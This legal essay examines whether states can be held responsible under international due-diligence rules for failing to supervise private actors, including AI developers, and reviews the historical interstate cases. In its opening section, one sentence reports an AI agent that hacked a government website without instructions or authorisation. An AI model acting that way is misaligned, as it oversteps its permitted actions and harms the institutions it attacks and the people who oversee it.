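# Why states are rarely held responsible for failing to control private actors, and what that means for deterring AI harm

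## What a due-diligence claim between states is

A company in state A builds an AI model and releases it to the public. A criminal group uses the model to break into hospital networks in state B, the hospitals lose the use of their records and equipment for a week, and patients die. B's police can look for the attackers, and the hospitals can try to sue the company. Under international law, B may also have a complaint against A itself, because A could have supervised the company and did too little. Due diligence is the reasonable care a state must take to prevent private actors under its jurisdiction or control from harming other states. B makes an interstate claim when it demands, before a court or tribunal or through diplomacy, that A answer for breaking international law.

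The hospital case is invented, but similar, less serious incidents have already happened. *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, mentions an OpenAI agent that hacked an Australian government website without instructions or authorisation.

### Why the company's act is not the state's own

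In international law, attribution is the rule that decides whose conduct counts as the state's. The conduct of parliament, courts, ministries, police and provincial governments all counts. So does the conduct of people who act on the instructions of those bodies or under their direction or control, and of entities that the state has empowered to exercise governmental authority. A private company's conduct normally does not. International law does not make a state answer for everything its citizens and corporations do, partly to confine responsibility to the state as an organisation and partly to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account. So the company's release is not A's conduct unless A's government directed it or later adopted it as its own act. The criminals' attack is not A's conduct either.

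B's claim avoids this obstacle. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the usual restatement of the rules, provides that a state can commit a wrongful act through an omission as well as an action. If A's legislature passed no law on dangerous models, or its regulator failed to enforce one, that omission is A's own. In the textbook comparison, a host state is responsible for failing to take the necessary steps to protect an embassy, though not for the conduct of the private individuals who storm it.

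A also cannot defend itself by saying that its own statutes allowed the release, because international law, not domestic law, decides whether a state's conduct was wrongful. Britain made a similar argument in the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, a dispute with the United States over the duties of a neutral power during the American Civil War. Britain defined due diligence as the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic concerns. The arbitrators objected that this definition overlooked a neutral state's obligation to amend its laws when they were insufficient.

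### What state B must show

To win, B would have to establish:

1. a duty that binds A and covers this sort of harm;
2. a risk that A knew about, or should have known about;
3. means by which A could have reduced the risk;
4. action by A that fell short of what the risk called for;
5. if B wants compensation, damage that A's failure caused.

B could rely on two main duties. The first comes from the 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment, in which the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights. The second is the duty to prevent significant transboundary harm, which the International Law Commission, a body of jurists elected by the UN General Assembly to codify and develop international law, set out in articles it adopted in 2001. Article 3 would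 require the "State of origin" to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent such harm or at least minimise the risk. The Commission's commentary defines "significant" as more than detectable but not necessarily serious, and includes measurable damage to human health, industry or property. Patients' deaths would easily meet that threshold. B might have more difficulty with the articles' scope, because the Commission limited them to activities that threaten harm through their physical consequences and had dams and chemical works in mind more than software.

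Knowledge is harder, because the two candidates seem to require knowledge of different things. Under the *Corfu Channel* approach, A must have known that somebody was using its territory to wrong B. The ICJ added that the mere presence of the source on a state's territory does not prove the state knew. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, traces how governments applied this idea to cyberattacks. A UN group of governmental experts wrote in 2021 that a state must be aware of the wrongful activity, or have received notice of it in good faith. The experts did not ask states to monitor everything on their networks. If that is the test, A is probably not responsible, because nobody told it about the attack on the hospitals until the attack was over, and the attackers may never have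 used a computer in A.

In the prevention articles, by contrast, the International Law Commission wrote that a state does not bear the risk of unforeseeable consequences but has a continuing obligation to find out which activities under its jurisdiction are risky. On this approach, B need not show that A knew of the attack, only that A knew, or with proper inquiry would have known, that the model could do this kind of damage in the wrong hands. A government that had tested the model, or read the developer's test results, could hardly deny knowing this. A government that had chosen not to investigate would be in a worse position under the articles than under the cyber norm. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, urged fellow members of the Commission to examine the "ought to have known" standard more closely, arguing that technological capability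 raises the threshold of what a state should know.

A's means to act depend a good deal on timing. UNIDIR describes this condition as power over the source of the risk. Before the release, A has plenty of that power, since it can demand tests, impose security rules or forbid the release. Afterwards, its power depends on how the company released the model. If customers can reach the model only through the company's servers, A can still order the company to cut off access. If the company published the model's weights, the files needed to run it, copies will be on machines all over the world and A can do little about them. B's lawyers would therefore focus on what A failed to do before the release.

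Damage is the last issue, and it matters only for some remedies. Under the general definition, a wrongful act is conduct that is attributable to a state and breaches one of its obligations. Loss is not required unless a particular rule requires it. B could in principle obtain a finding that A broke the law without proving what the outage cost. To get compensation, B has to show a causal link between A's failure and the harm, even though a company and a criminal group each made their own decisions in between.

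### Adequate effort, and how it rises with the risk

Due diligence is an obligation of conduct, meaning a duty to make adequate efforts rather than to guarantee a result. The failure of the hospitals therefore does not by itself put A in breach. If A had required testing, inspected the company and acted on warnings, it would have met its duty even if the criminals had still got through. The duty does require much more than a token effort. *Due Diligence in International Law* (Ridings 2025), a talk to European governments' legal advisers by the member of the Commission who leads its work on the subject, describes it as a duty to "deploy adequate means, to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost".

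In practice, due diligence requires a state to adopt policies, usually as laws and regulations, and then to enforce them. A state that passed a strict AI statute but had no inspectors would fail the second requirement. The International Law Commission also expected national laws to incorporate accepted international standards, which a court can then use to assess the state's conduct. Many such standards exist for dams and chemical plants, but hardly any exist so far for the most capable AI models, so a court would have little guidance in deciding what counts as reasonable supervision.

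The more dangerous an activity is, the more care a state must take. The Commission defined risk as the combined effect of how probable an accident is and how bad it would be. This is similar to an expected loss, though the Commission gave no formula. The articles cover activities with a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disastrous harm, but not those with a very low probability of harm that is only significant. For ultra-hazardous activities, the Commission called for a much higher standard in designing policies and much more vigour in enforcing them. The standard also changes over time, because a state must keep up with technological and scientific developments.

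Besson's (2023) Hague Academy lectures, *Due Diligence in International Law*, list other factors that affect the standard, alongside the degree of risk and the severity of the possible harm: the state's knowledge, its capacity to adopt measures, its control over the source, and the vulnerability of those the duty protects. A would face a demanding standard on most of these counts if it is rich, can easily exercise control over the developer and knows that hospitals are exposed. A poor state owes less, though poverty does not release it from the duty altogether.

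The sliding scale is hard to apply to AI because it depends partly on the probability of harm, and experts disagree, sometimes by orders of magnitude, about how likely the worst outcomes are. The Commission partly addressed this kind of uncertainty through precaution, under which a state may have to act even without full scientific certainty where serious or irreversible damage is possible. How much the state must do is much less clear. The ICJ called the standard "stringent" in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, but Ridings remarked that nobody has explained what a stringent standard requires that a lower one does not.

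### One general rule or a standard inside other rules

Lawyers disagree about whether due diligence is a rule in its own right. Some think it is, and that every state must take reasonable care that activities under its control do not harm the rights of others, whatever the activity or harm. Others think it is only the level of effort that some other duty requires, such as the duty to prevent environmental damage or genocide. They would therefore ask which duty state A was supposed to carry out diligently.

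B's case could depend on whether the general rule exists. If it does, B can invoke it for an AI-enabled attack on hospitals even though no treaty deals with such attacks. Otherwise, B must first find a particular rule that covers them, and the obvious candidate is unsettled. In 2015 the UN's governmental experts agreed only on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow cyberattacks from their territory. Some states argue that the norm is binding law, but UNIDIR reports that states remain divided over its legal status, what a state must know for it to apply, and how much harm triggers it.

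Both views have respectable support. The general rule is older, and Ridings traces it from nineteenth-century ideas of sovereignty through *Corfu Channel* to the positions many governments now take on cyberspace. By the early 2000s most scholars had come to prefer the narrower reading, and the ICJ used its language in 2025 when it called due diligence a "standard of conduct". But the Court was answering questions about climate change, and Ridings (2026), in *Due Diligence at a Crossroads*, a Cambridge lecture, noted that the judges did not say whether a broader obligation covers non-environmental harms. Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2021), in *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law*, goes further and proposes that the law should move due diligence from the rules on what states must do to the rules on when a state is responsible, so that it could help settle responsibility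 for what private actors do. Mackenzie-Gray Scott acknowledges that this differs from the conventional understanding. As things stand, B would be wise to plead a particular rule alongside the general one.

The International Law Commission may eventually settle some of this, but not soon. It took up due diligence as a separate topic in 2025 and appointed Ridings as Special Rapporteur, the member who drafts the reports. Her first report, dated 4 March 2026, surveys the material since the late nineteenth century and sets out questions. *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)* (2026), the Commission's official account of the year, records that members debated the report in plenary and mentions no draft rules on the topic. In the debate, Oyarzábal agreed that it was too early to take a firm position on the legal character of due diligence and asked for a more prescriptive second report. He also warned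 against copying environmental law wholesale, and recalled that a study group of the International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, had ended its work on the subject because it found no workable method for comparing fields. The Commission next meets in April 2027, and its work can take many years. The articles on the immunity of state officials that it finished in 2026 had been on its programme since 2007. Whatever it produces on due diligence will not bind states by itself.

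### Which states could be on the receiving end

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, are few and are based in very few countries. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California. The leading Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Mistral is based in France, and Google runs much of its AI research from London through Google DeepMind. A developer's home state is the state where it is based and which can regulate it. For nearly all frontier models, the developer's home state is the United States or China.

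Other governments have some power over these companies. The International Law Commission defined the state of origin by territory, jurisdiction or control, which could include a country that hosts a data centre where a company trains or runs its models. The European Union can set conditions for selling a model in its market. But a state that hosts some servers or customers cannot examine a company's internal work, or stop a release worldwide, the way its home state can. Most claims about a failure to supervise a frontier developer would therefore be against the United States or China.

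The two-state example also makes the law look a little more workable than it is. The attackers might live in state C and rent servers in state D, and B would then have to consider four governments, counting its own. Allinson (2026) argues more broadly in *State Responsibility in Crisis* that the rules of responsibility grew out of disputes in which one state injured another through a discrete act with a traceable cause, and that they work less well when private contractors and AI-supported systems are involved.

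### Three questions to keep apart

Whether A has a duty, whether B could prove a breach in court, and whether the prospect of a case would make A more careful are separate questions. The first depends on legal sources. The duty seems to exist in some form, but there is real doubt about how far it covers harm done through software. To prove a breach, B would need a court with jurisdiction over A and evidence held mostly by A and the company. Whether the prospect of such a case changes how A supervises its developers beforehand depends on how governments behave, which can't be learned from treaties or judgments. A government can owe a duty that no court ever applies, and it can regulate AI strictly for reasons unrelated to the risk of a claim.

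## Cases in which a state was held responsible for failing to control private actors

Since 1872, international courts and tribunals have held states responsible for failing to control private actors in about ten disputes. The total depends on who counts as a private actor and whether one includes disputes in which the tribunal did not actually decide that the state had been careless. Only three concern private businesses, and the claimant received money in only two of those. In both, the defendant had made an important concession by treaty before arbitration began.

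### The cases and the counting rules

The table includes a dispute if one state brought a claim against another, an international court or tribunal decided it, and the decision rested at least partly on the defendant's failure to prevent, stop, investigate or punish conduct that was not its own. These criteria are broader than due diligence in the strict sense, because they cover failures to punish a crime afterwards and one case, Myanmar's, in which the victims lived in the defendant state. The table excludes settlements, advisory opinions, and the many rulings by human rights courts and investment tribunals in favour of individuals and companies whom a state had failed to protect.

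The claims commissions of the 1920s decided many similar claims about murders and assaults. These claims count as one entry here because crimes in Mexico during and after its revolution would otherwise dominate the list.

| Case | Private actor | Finding | Remedy | Route to the tribunal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alabama* (1872), United States v. Britain | A shipbuilder near Liverpool, working for Confederate agents | Britain failed to stop a warship from leaving | $15.5 million in gold, for this and two other ships | Treaty of 1871, made for the dispute |
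| Claims commissions of the 1920s; example: Janes (1926), United States v. Mexico | A dismissed mine worker who shot the mine's superintendent | Mexico failed to pursue the killer properly | $12,000 | Claims treaty of 1923 |
| *Trail Smelter* (1938 and 1941), United States v. Canada | A mining and smelting company | Canada answerable for damage from the smelter's fumes | $78,000, on top of $350,000 fixed by treaty; permanent emission controls | Treaty of 1935, made for the dispute |
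| *Corfu Channel* (1949), Britain v. Albania | Unknown minelayers | Albania must have known of the mines and gave no warning | £843,947 | Albania's letter accepting jurisdiction, then a special agreement |
| Tehran hostages (1980), United States v. Iran | Militants who seized the US embassy | Iran failed to protect the embassy, and later adopted the occupation as its own act | Orders to free the hostages and return the buildings; reparation in principle, with no sum | Compromissory clauses in treaties on diplomats and consuls |
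| *Armed Activities* (2005), DRC v. Uganda | Rebel groups and looters in Ituri, in eastern Congo | Uganda, the occupying power, failed to restrain them | $325 million, set in 2022, which also covers the acts of Uganda's own army | Optional clause declarations |
| *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007) | The Bosnian Serb army | Serbia failed to prevent and punish genocide at Srebrenica | Declaration of breach; order to hand suspects to the UN criminal tribunal | Compromissory clause, Genocide Convention |
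| *South China Sea* (2016), Philippines v. China | Chinese fishing vessels | China failed to stop them from taking endangered species and from fishing in Philippine waters | Declaration of breach | Compulsory arbitration under the law of the sea convention |
| *Ukraine v. Russia* (2024) | People suspected of funding armed groups in Ukraine | Russia failed to investigate them | Declaration of breach | Compromissory clause, terrorism financing convention |
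| *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) | Civilians who joined attacks on the Rohingya | Myanmar failed to prevent and punish their acts, besides committing genocide itself | Restitution, prosecutions, new laws, guarantees of non-repetition; compensation, with the sum still open | Compromissory clause, Genocide Convention |
| *Not counted:* *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina v. Uruguay | A Finnish company's pulp mill | Uruguay failed to notify and negotiate; no failure to control pollution | Declaration of breach | Compromissory clause in a river treaty |

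The count falls quickly as the rule gets closer to the situation of an AI developer.

| Rule | Cases | Total | Without the doubtful entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure to control non-state actors | All except *Pulp Mills* | 10 | 8 |
| Private business only | *Alabama*, *Trail Smelter*, *South China Sea* | 3 | 2 |
| Private business, with money paid | *Alabama*, *Trail Smelter* | 2 | 1 |

The doubtful cases are *Corfu Channel* and *Trail Smelter*. In October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than three dozen sailors died. Britain had no direct evidence that Albania had laid the mines (Criddle and Fox-Decent 2026, *Pollution*). The ICJ reasoned that somebody had laid them recently, in waters that Albania watched continuously, so Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships. But the Court never established who laid them. Britain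 suspected the Yugoslav navy, and if that was right, the most quoted judgment on private actors did not involve a private actor. *Trail Smelter* is doubtful for a different reason.

Some readers will also want to exclude the cases involving the Bosnian Serb army and the Ituri rebels, because organised armed forces have little in common with a company. Excluding them would leave six cases.

The ICJ's ruling against Uganda could arguably be added to the count of cases involving businesses. The court held that Uganda's duties in Ituri extended to looting by private persons, and it noted that senior Ugandan officers had helped commercial firms trade in the region's minerals. Part of the $325 million was for plundered natural resources. But the judges did not separate what traders took from what soldiers and rebels took, and Uganda owed the duty because its army occupied the territory.

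### Ships, fishing boats and a pulp mill

The *Alabama* arbitration is the case whose facts most resemble an AI claim. A private yard at Birkenhead built the ship for agents of the Confederacy. American diplomats identified it while it was still under construction and asked Britain to detain it. The government gave the order only after the ship had sailed in July 1862. The ship took on guns outside British waters and spent two years capturing and burning American merchant ships. The arbitrators held that Britain had failed to use due diligence, because it had not taken effective measures in time despite the warnings, and because its detention order came too late to carry out. Britain lost most of its power to act once the ship sailed, much as a home state would once a dangerous model's weights were published.

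Unlike the *Trail Smelter* tribunal, the *Alabama* arbitrators did judge whether a government had been careful enough. In the Treaty of Washington of 1871, Britain agreed to let them apply three written rules on what a neutral state must do about warships, while maintaining that those rules had not been binding when the ship escaped. Because Britain had accepted the rules for the arbitration, the United States had to prove only that Britain had broken them. No treaty contains comparable rules for AI models.

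In the *South China Sea* arbitration, the private actors were Chinese fishing crews, who had harvested giant clams, corals and sea turtles on disputed reefs and fished in waters where only the Philippines had the right to permit it. The tribunal treated the boats as private and held China responsible for failing to supervise them with due diligence. China's knowledge was easier to prove than a state's would probably be in most such claims, because Chinese government ships had escorted some of the boats. China refused to take part in the case and rejected the award.

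Argentina won only part of its case in *Pulp Mills*, a dispute over Uruguay's decision to let a Finnish company build a large mill on the river between them. The ICJ held that Uruguay should have informed the joint river commission and negotiated with Argentina before authorising the works, and that it had done neither properly. Argentina lost its main claim, that Uruguay had failed to stop the mill from polluting the river, for lack of evidence. The only remedy was a declaration that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties, and the mill kept operating. Including the case would raise the number of business disputes from three to four, but the ICJ did not find that Uruguay had failed to control the company.

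### Trail Smelter

Trail is a town in British Columbia, about seven miles north of the American border. In the late 1920s its zinc and lead smelter, one of the largest in the world, released great quantities of sulphur dioxide from a 409-foot stack. The fumes damaged timber, orchards, gardens and pasture on farms across the border in Washington State. The site made the damage worse, because the Columbia River runs south from Trail through a valley only one or two miles wide, with mountains on both sides, and the wind generally blows down it towards Washington.

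The Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company of Canada had faced such complaints before. In Canada, it bought the affected land or paid the owners for a "smoke easement", a right to let its fumes drift over their property. *The Trail Smelter Case Re-examined* (Van de Kerkhof, 2011) explains why the two sides could not settle the Washington dispute in the usual ways. A 1921 state law barred foreigners from owning land, so the company could not buy the farmers out. Some farmers took money to drop their claims, but most refused. They could not sue, because Washington courts had no jurisdiction over the company and Canadian courts were closed to them. They went to their congressmen, and in 1927 the US government took up the case.

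The two governments first asked the International Joint Commission, which they had set up under a 1909 treaty on boundary waters, to investigate. Its report, *Injury to property in the State of Washington* (1931), put all damage up to the start of 1932 at $350,000. The commission refused compensation for trade lost by businesses in the nearby town of Northport and for taxes the county said it had lost, because it considered these losses too remote. It also recommended that the company keep cutting its emissions until the fumes did no damage in the United States.

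By then the company was building three units at the plant to turn sulphur dioxide into sulphuric acid. Together with a smaller pilot plant, they would extract 123.6 tons of sulphur a day, about 35 per cent of the plant's sulphur emissions. The cost was over $10 million, nearly thirty times the proposed indemnity, and the company had already spent most of it when the commissioners reported. It used much of the acid to make fertiliser, which it could sell. The commissioners expected the damage to be much smaller, or gone, by the end of 1931.

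The United States complained that the damage was continuing, and in 1935 it signed a second agreement with Canada. The text of that agreement opens the *Trail smelter case* (1941) in the UN's Reports of International Arbitral Awards. Canada agreed to have the $350,000 paid for all damage before 1932. A tribunal of one American, one Canadian and a Belgian chairman would decide four further questions: whether the smelter had caused damage since then and what indemnity was due, whether it should have to stop, what controls it should operate under, and what compensation should be paid as a result of those decisions.

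The arbitrators toured the valley, inspected the smelter and heard evidence in three cities in 1937. Each government had appointed a scientist to assist them, but they still found the data "inadequate and unsatisfactory" for a permanent decision. They told the governments, which gave them until the end of 1940 to finish. In their first decision, in April 1938, they awarded $78,000 for 1932 to 1937, the full and final indemnity for that period according to InforMEA, a UN database of environmental law. They also put the smelter under temporary controls to study the results.

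In their final decision, in March 1941, the arbitrators found no further damage since the first award. They held that a state may not let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury, and that Canada was responsible in international law for the smelter's conduct. The smelter had to refrain from causing damage in Washington State and follow a permanent regime that tied its hourly sulphur emissions to the season, the wind and the turbulence of the air. In the growing season, if an instrument down the valley showed 0.3 parts per million of sulphur dioxide for two consecutive twenty-minute periods while the wind was unfavourable, the company had to cut its emissions by four tons of sulphur an hour, or stop them altogether in the worst conditions. If damage still occurred, the two governments would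 agree on an indemnity.

The sums total $428,000. The company made its largest known investment before either award, so neither award could have prompted it. The complaint may have helped, since the US government had taken up the farmers' case in 1927 and the company could see that somebody would eventually make it pay or cut back.

### Why Trail Smelter would help little in a contested AI claim

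The 1941 statement of principle is much weaker than its fame suggests as a precedent for holding an unwilling government responsible for its supervision of a company. Lawyers cite it constantly, and Criddle and Fox-Decent call it a cornerstone of international environmental law.

The arbitrators noted in 1938 that Canada had "assumed" an international responsibility for the damage by signing the 1935 agreement, so they only had to decide how much damage there was and how to stop it. They never had to ask what a reasonably careful Canadian government would have done about the smelter in the 1920s, or whether Canada had fallen short of that. Their later statement that Canada was responsible for the smelter's conduct also fits badly with the ordinary rule on attribution. A home state facing a claim over an AI model would deny the duty, the breach and probably the damage, and *Trail Smelter*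 contains almost no reasoning on breach. Criddle and Fox-Decent even consider Canada to have met the standard of due diligence, because it cooperated with the United States and went to arbitration.

The arbitrators also had unusual legal sources. The agreement required them to apply American law alongside international law, and to consider both governments' desire for a solution fair to everyone concerned. American courts had already ruled on pollution that crossed from one US state into another. A tribunal hearing an AI dispute would have no comparable body of decisions on models that cause harm abroad.

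The farmers' evidence was about as good as evidence of cross-border harm gets, because there was one source, one pollutant and a narrow valley with recording instruments along it. Even so, the tribunal needed several more growing seasons to settle the controls. Tracing a hospital's failure to a developer's release of a model would be much harder. The main remedy, a permanent regime of controls, would also be difficult to apply to AI. It made sense for a smelter, which emits sulphur continuously and can reduce its emissions. A tribunal could impose similar controls on a model that stays on the company's servers, but not on published weights.

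The two governments may have agreed to arbitrate partly because each had industry that could harm the other. The United States had industrial plants near the border, in Detroit, Buffalo and Niagara Falls, so any principle it established against Canada could later be applied to it. Van de Kerkhof thinks this made Washington cautious but was not decisive. John Read later wrote that the subject of the dispute did not directly concern the two governments and that the Americans were not claiming against the Canadian government at all. According to van de Kerkhof, it was the only time that governments had used such a procedure for a private dispute about cross-border environmental damage. The United States and China might one day see a similar mutual interest in rules for AI accidents, because each has developers that could harm the other. A country with no frontier developers has less to offer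 in negotiating such rules.

### Individuals, militants and armies

The remaining cases involve people or groups that no regulator licensed. They offer less guidance on supervising businesses, but they show more clearly what a tribunal looks for when a state contests the claim.

In the *Laura M. B. Janes Case* (1926), a dismissed worker in northern Mexico had shot and killed Byron Janes, the American superintendent of a mine, in front of witnesses. The local authorities pursued the killer so slowly and half-heartedly that they never caught him. The General Claims Commission, which the United States and Mexico had created to settle claims by each other's citizens, held Mexico responsible for its own failure to act, not for the murder. It awarded the family $12,000, which included compensation for the distress and insecurity that Mexico's inaction had caused them. If a tribunal used that approach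 in an AI case, compensation would depend on how serious the government's neglect was, and could be far less than the victims' losses.

Other claims before the General Claims Commission followed the same pattern. A Mexican gunman shot George Kennedy and permanently crippled him, and the Commission allowed the claim because a judge had given the gunman only two months in prison. It used the *Janes* rule for part of the damages but found no proof that Mexico had failed to protect Kennedy beforehand. In a claim for a wounded consular officer, the Commission did find a failure to protect, citing the special protection owed to consuls. *Thomas H. Youmans (U.S.A.) v. United Mexican States* (1926) only doubtfully belongs in this group, because the state itself committed part of the wrong. After a mob attacked several Americans, the soldiers Mexico sent to protect them opened fire on the Americans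 instead.

Claimants also lost some of these cases, and the best known loss shows how far a state could fall short without incurring responsibility. In *L. F. H. Neer and Pauline Neer (U.S.A.) v. United Mexican States* (1926), nobody had been brought to justice for a murder, but the General Claims Commission rejected the claim because the evidence did not show an outrage, or a failure so plain that every reasonable person would recognise it. Due diligence is now more demanding in many fields, but a government accused of supervising AI poorly would probably still cite the *Neer* standard.

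The commission heard claims by Mexico as well as against it. In the Galván claim of 1927, it found against the United States because Texas authorities had let years go by without trying a man indicted for killing a Mexican citizen. China lost a case of the same general type over fishing boats, so the two states that host nearly all frontier AI developers have each lost at least one such case.

In the Tehran case, the ICJ divided the events into two stages. When militants overran the American embassy in November 1979, Iran was responsible only for its own inaction. It knew of the danger and had the means to protect the building, but did nothing. Once Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed the occupation and refused to end it, the militants' continuing acts became acts of the Iranian state. Only the first stage was a failure to control private actors. In principle, a government that publicly backed a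 developer's harmful deployment after the event could likewise become responsible for the developer's conduct, not just its own inaction.

*Bosnia v. Serbia* is the clearest modern ruling. The ICJ held that the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica was genocide and that the Bosnian Serb forces who carried it out were not acting for Serbia, but that Serbia was still responsible for failing to prevent it. According to Schabas's *Prevention of Genocide* (2025), Serbia breached its duty by failing to put pressure on those forces, over which it had a great deal of influence. Bosnia received a declaration of breach but no compensation, because the Court did not find a sufficient causal link between the breach and the massacre. In *Ukraine v. Russia*, Ukraine alleged a broad failure to prevent Russians from funding armed groups in eastern Ukraine, but the Court upheld only the claim that Russia had failed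 to investigate suspects whom Ukraine had named.

### The two findings against Myanmar

On 19 November 2026 the ICJ found for the first time that a state had itself committed genocide. A second, much shorter part of the judgment matters more for the question of controlling private actors.

The Court's first finding, by nine votes to six, concerns Myanmar's own forces. In 2017 they carried out "clearance operations" against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in the west of the country, in which at least 10,000 people died. The Court inferred from the pattern of killing, rape and destruction that the forces intended to destroy a substantial part of the group. A claim over a private developer could not rest on a similar finding, because these were the state's own soldiers.

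The second finding, as the UN's investigators summarise it in the IIMM's *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*, was that Myanmar failed to prevent and punish genocide by individuals acting alongside the security forces. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an online guide to the judgment, adds that Myanmar did nothing to hold back civilians who joined the attacks. The vote on prevention was again nine to six, presumably because a judge who was not persuaded that genocide had taken place could hardly find that Myanmar had failed to prevent it. The vote on failure to punish was eleven to four. The Court held Myanmar responsible for these failures even though it rejected, by fourteen votes to one, the allegation that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide.

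In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the International Court of Justice spent 164 paragraphs on whether Myanmar had committed genocide and 18 on whether it had failed to prevent it, which suggests the second question needed much less work. Myanmar's soldiers were at the scene, taking part in the same attacks as the civilians, so there was little dispute about what the state knew or could have done. Pavlopoulos points out in *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide* (2026) that the Court recognised that a breach may occur once there is a serious risk of genocide. But a government that had merely regulated a company too lightly would be in a very different position from Myanmar. *Bosnia v. Serbia* is the better comparison because Serbia was responsible only for failing to prevent and punish what others did, as Scheffer notes in *With Genocide Ruling, Justice Finally Descends Upon Myanmar and the Rohingya*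 (2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations.

The remedies are more relevant to AI than the facts. The Court ordered Myanmar to pass legislation giving full effect to the Genocide Convention, investigate and prosecute suspects, let displaced Rohingya return, and compensate them. It left the amount of compensation to a later phase and gave Myanmar two years to report on what it has done. None of these orders rests solely on Myanmar's failure to prevent genocide, but an order to change domestic law is close to what a state harmed by poor AI supervision might want. However, the Genocide Convention expressly requires its parties to enact such laws, and no treaty yet imposes an equally clear duty on the home states of AI developers.

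Hofbauer and Janig, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026), highlight the guarantees of non-repetition. The ICJ has usually refused to order them because it presumes that a state will not repeat conduct the Court has declared unlawful. In practice, it had made exceptions only for states that openly defied its earlier orders. This time it weighed the nature of the obligation, the gravity of the breach and the risk of repetition, and pointed to Myanmar's continuing exclusion of the Rohingya and its denial that any harm had occurred. It declined The Gambia's request to order citizenship for the Rohingya. A claimant in an AI case could use the new test to ask for assurances about future supervision, although the breach would be much less grave.

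It is uncertain how firmly later courts will follow the judgment. Milanovic writes in *Gambia v. Myanmar* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the Court rarely divides so heavily in a case this important, and that the bench is changing. But the judges disagreed mainly about the evidence of genocidal intent, not about whether a state must restrain civilians who join in.

### What one can infer from ten cases

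Tribunals have held states responsible for their own failures when someone else did the damage, in disputes as different as shipbuilding, diplomatic protection, fishing and genocide.

These cases also suggest that, when a state contests the claim, proof that it knew of a specific danger from a specific source persuades tribunals. The defendant had such knowledge in nearly every contested case. Britain had received diplomatic notes about one ship, the *Alabama*. The American embassy had called Tehran for help. China's own vessels were beside the fishing boats, and Ukraine had given Russia names. Uganda is the main exception, and there the duty of vigilance came with military occupation. A claim that a government knew in general terms that advanced AI models were dangerous, and regulated them too loosely, would rest on less specific knowledge than most of the successful claimants could prove.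 The claim would be much closer to the *Alabama* case if a safety evaluation had warned the government about a particular model before its release.

The list cannot be used to calculate a state's chance of being held responsible, because it leaves out cases in which the injured state never complained, settled privately or had no tribunal to go to. Access to a tribunal also partly explains which subjects the recent cases cover. Genocide, terrorism financing and the law of the sea appear because treaties on those subjects let one party sue another, not because governments supervise companies well in other fields. For the same reason, the lack of any judgment about software does not mean that the duty excludes software.

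We also cannot tell from the list whether the prospect of a claim makes governments more careful, because a government that tightened its rules for fear of a claim, and so prevented the accident, would not appear in it. Britain strengthened its law on building ships for foreign wars in 1870, two years before the *Alabama* award settled the American claims. Those claims were one obvious reason, but the outbreak of war between France and Prussia that summer was another, and we cannot tell from the award how much each contributed.

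## Disasters, cyberattacks and AI incidents that led to no claim

The ten disputes that tribunals decided cover a tiny part of the harm that private actors have done across borders since 1872. Usually the injured state brought no claim against the other state, even after some of the worst industrial accidents of the last century. The reasons matter a good deal for AI. Due diligence may be working without much help from courts if home states mostly supervise dangerous businesses well. But if injured states bring no claim because they expect to lose, a government that neglects its AI developers has little reason to fear being held responsible.

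### Sandoz and Baia Mare

On 1 November 1986 a warehouse belonging to the Swiss chemical company Sandoz caught fire at Schweizerhalle, near Basel. *Sandoz chemical spill 25 years on*, from Germany's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), puts the amount of toxic chemicals in the fire at 1,350 tonnes. Water from the fire hoses washed more than 20 tonnes of a pesticide mixture into the Rhine, which carried it past France and Germany to the Netherlands. *Transboundary Water Pollution in Private International Law* (Jung, 2025) describes a massive loss of wildlife, a six-month fishing ban and an ecosystem that took several years to recover.

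The downstream states could have asked why Swiss authorities had let a company keep so much poison beside an international river with nothing to catch the run-off. The evidence would have been fairly good, because the pollution had one known source and affected one river. But none of them took Switzerland to a court or tribunal. According to Swissinfo, Sandoz instead paid 43 million Swiss francs in compensation to Switzerland, France, Germany and the Netherlands, and another 10 million to a fund for ecological research on the Rhine. Prosecutors charged two firefighters over the pollution, but none of the company's managers.

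The payment is probably the main reason no state brought a claim, but France may also have feared that a claim against Switzerland could encourage a Dutch one against France. A French potash mining company had been putting salt into the same river, and in 1976 the European Court of Justice ruled that victims of such pollution could sue either where the damage occurred or where it originated.

Private lawsuits also reduce the need for a government to step in. Jung gives the example of a professional fisher from Mulhouse, France, who loses six months' income. Under current rules, the fisher could sue Sandoz in Basel or in France. The farmers near the Trail smelter could sue neither at home nor where the smelter was based, which is partly why their government took up the case.

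Switzerland tightened its laws after the fire, even though no court had ruled against the country. Jung explains that it adopted new environmental rules and later made companies criminally liable for offences that can't be traced to any individual because the company is badly organised. The fire alone seems enough to explain these reforms.

A second river disaster raised the question of a home state's responsibility more directly. In late January 2000, a dam holding back mining waste overflowed or burst at a gold mine in Baia Mare, Romania. Schwabach's *From Schweizerhalle to Baia Mare* reports that at least 100,000 cubic metres of water containing cyanide and heavy metals escaped, most of which flowed toward Hungary. The Tisza, which supplied drinking water to two million Hungarians, was almost lifeless for nearly 1,000 kilometres.

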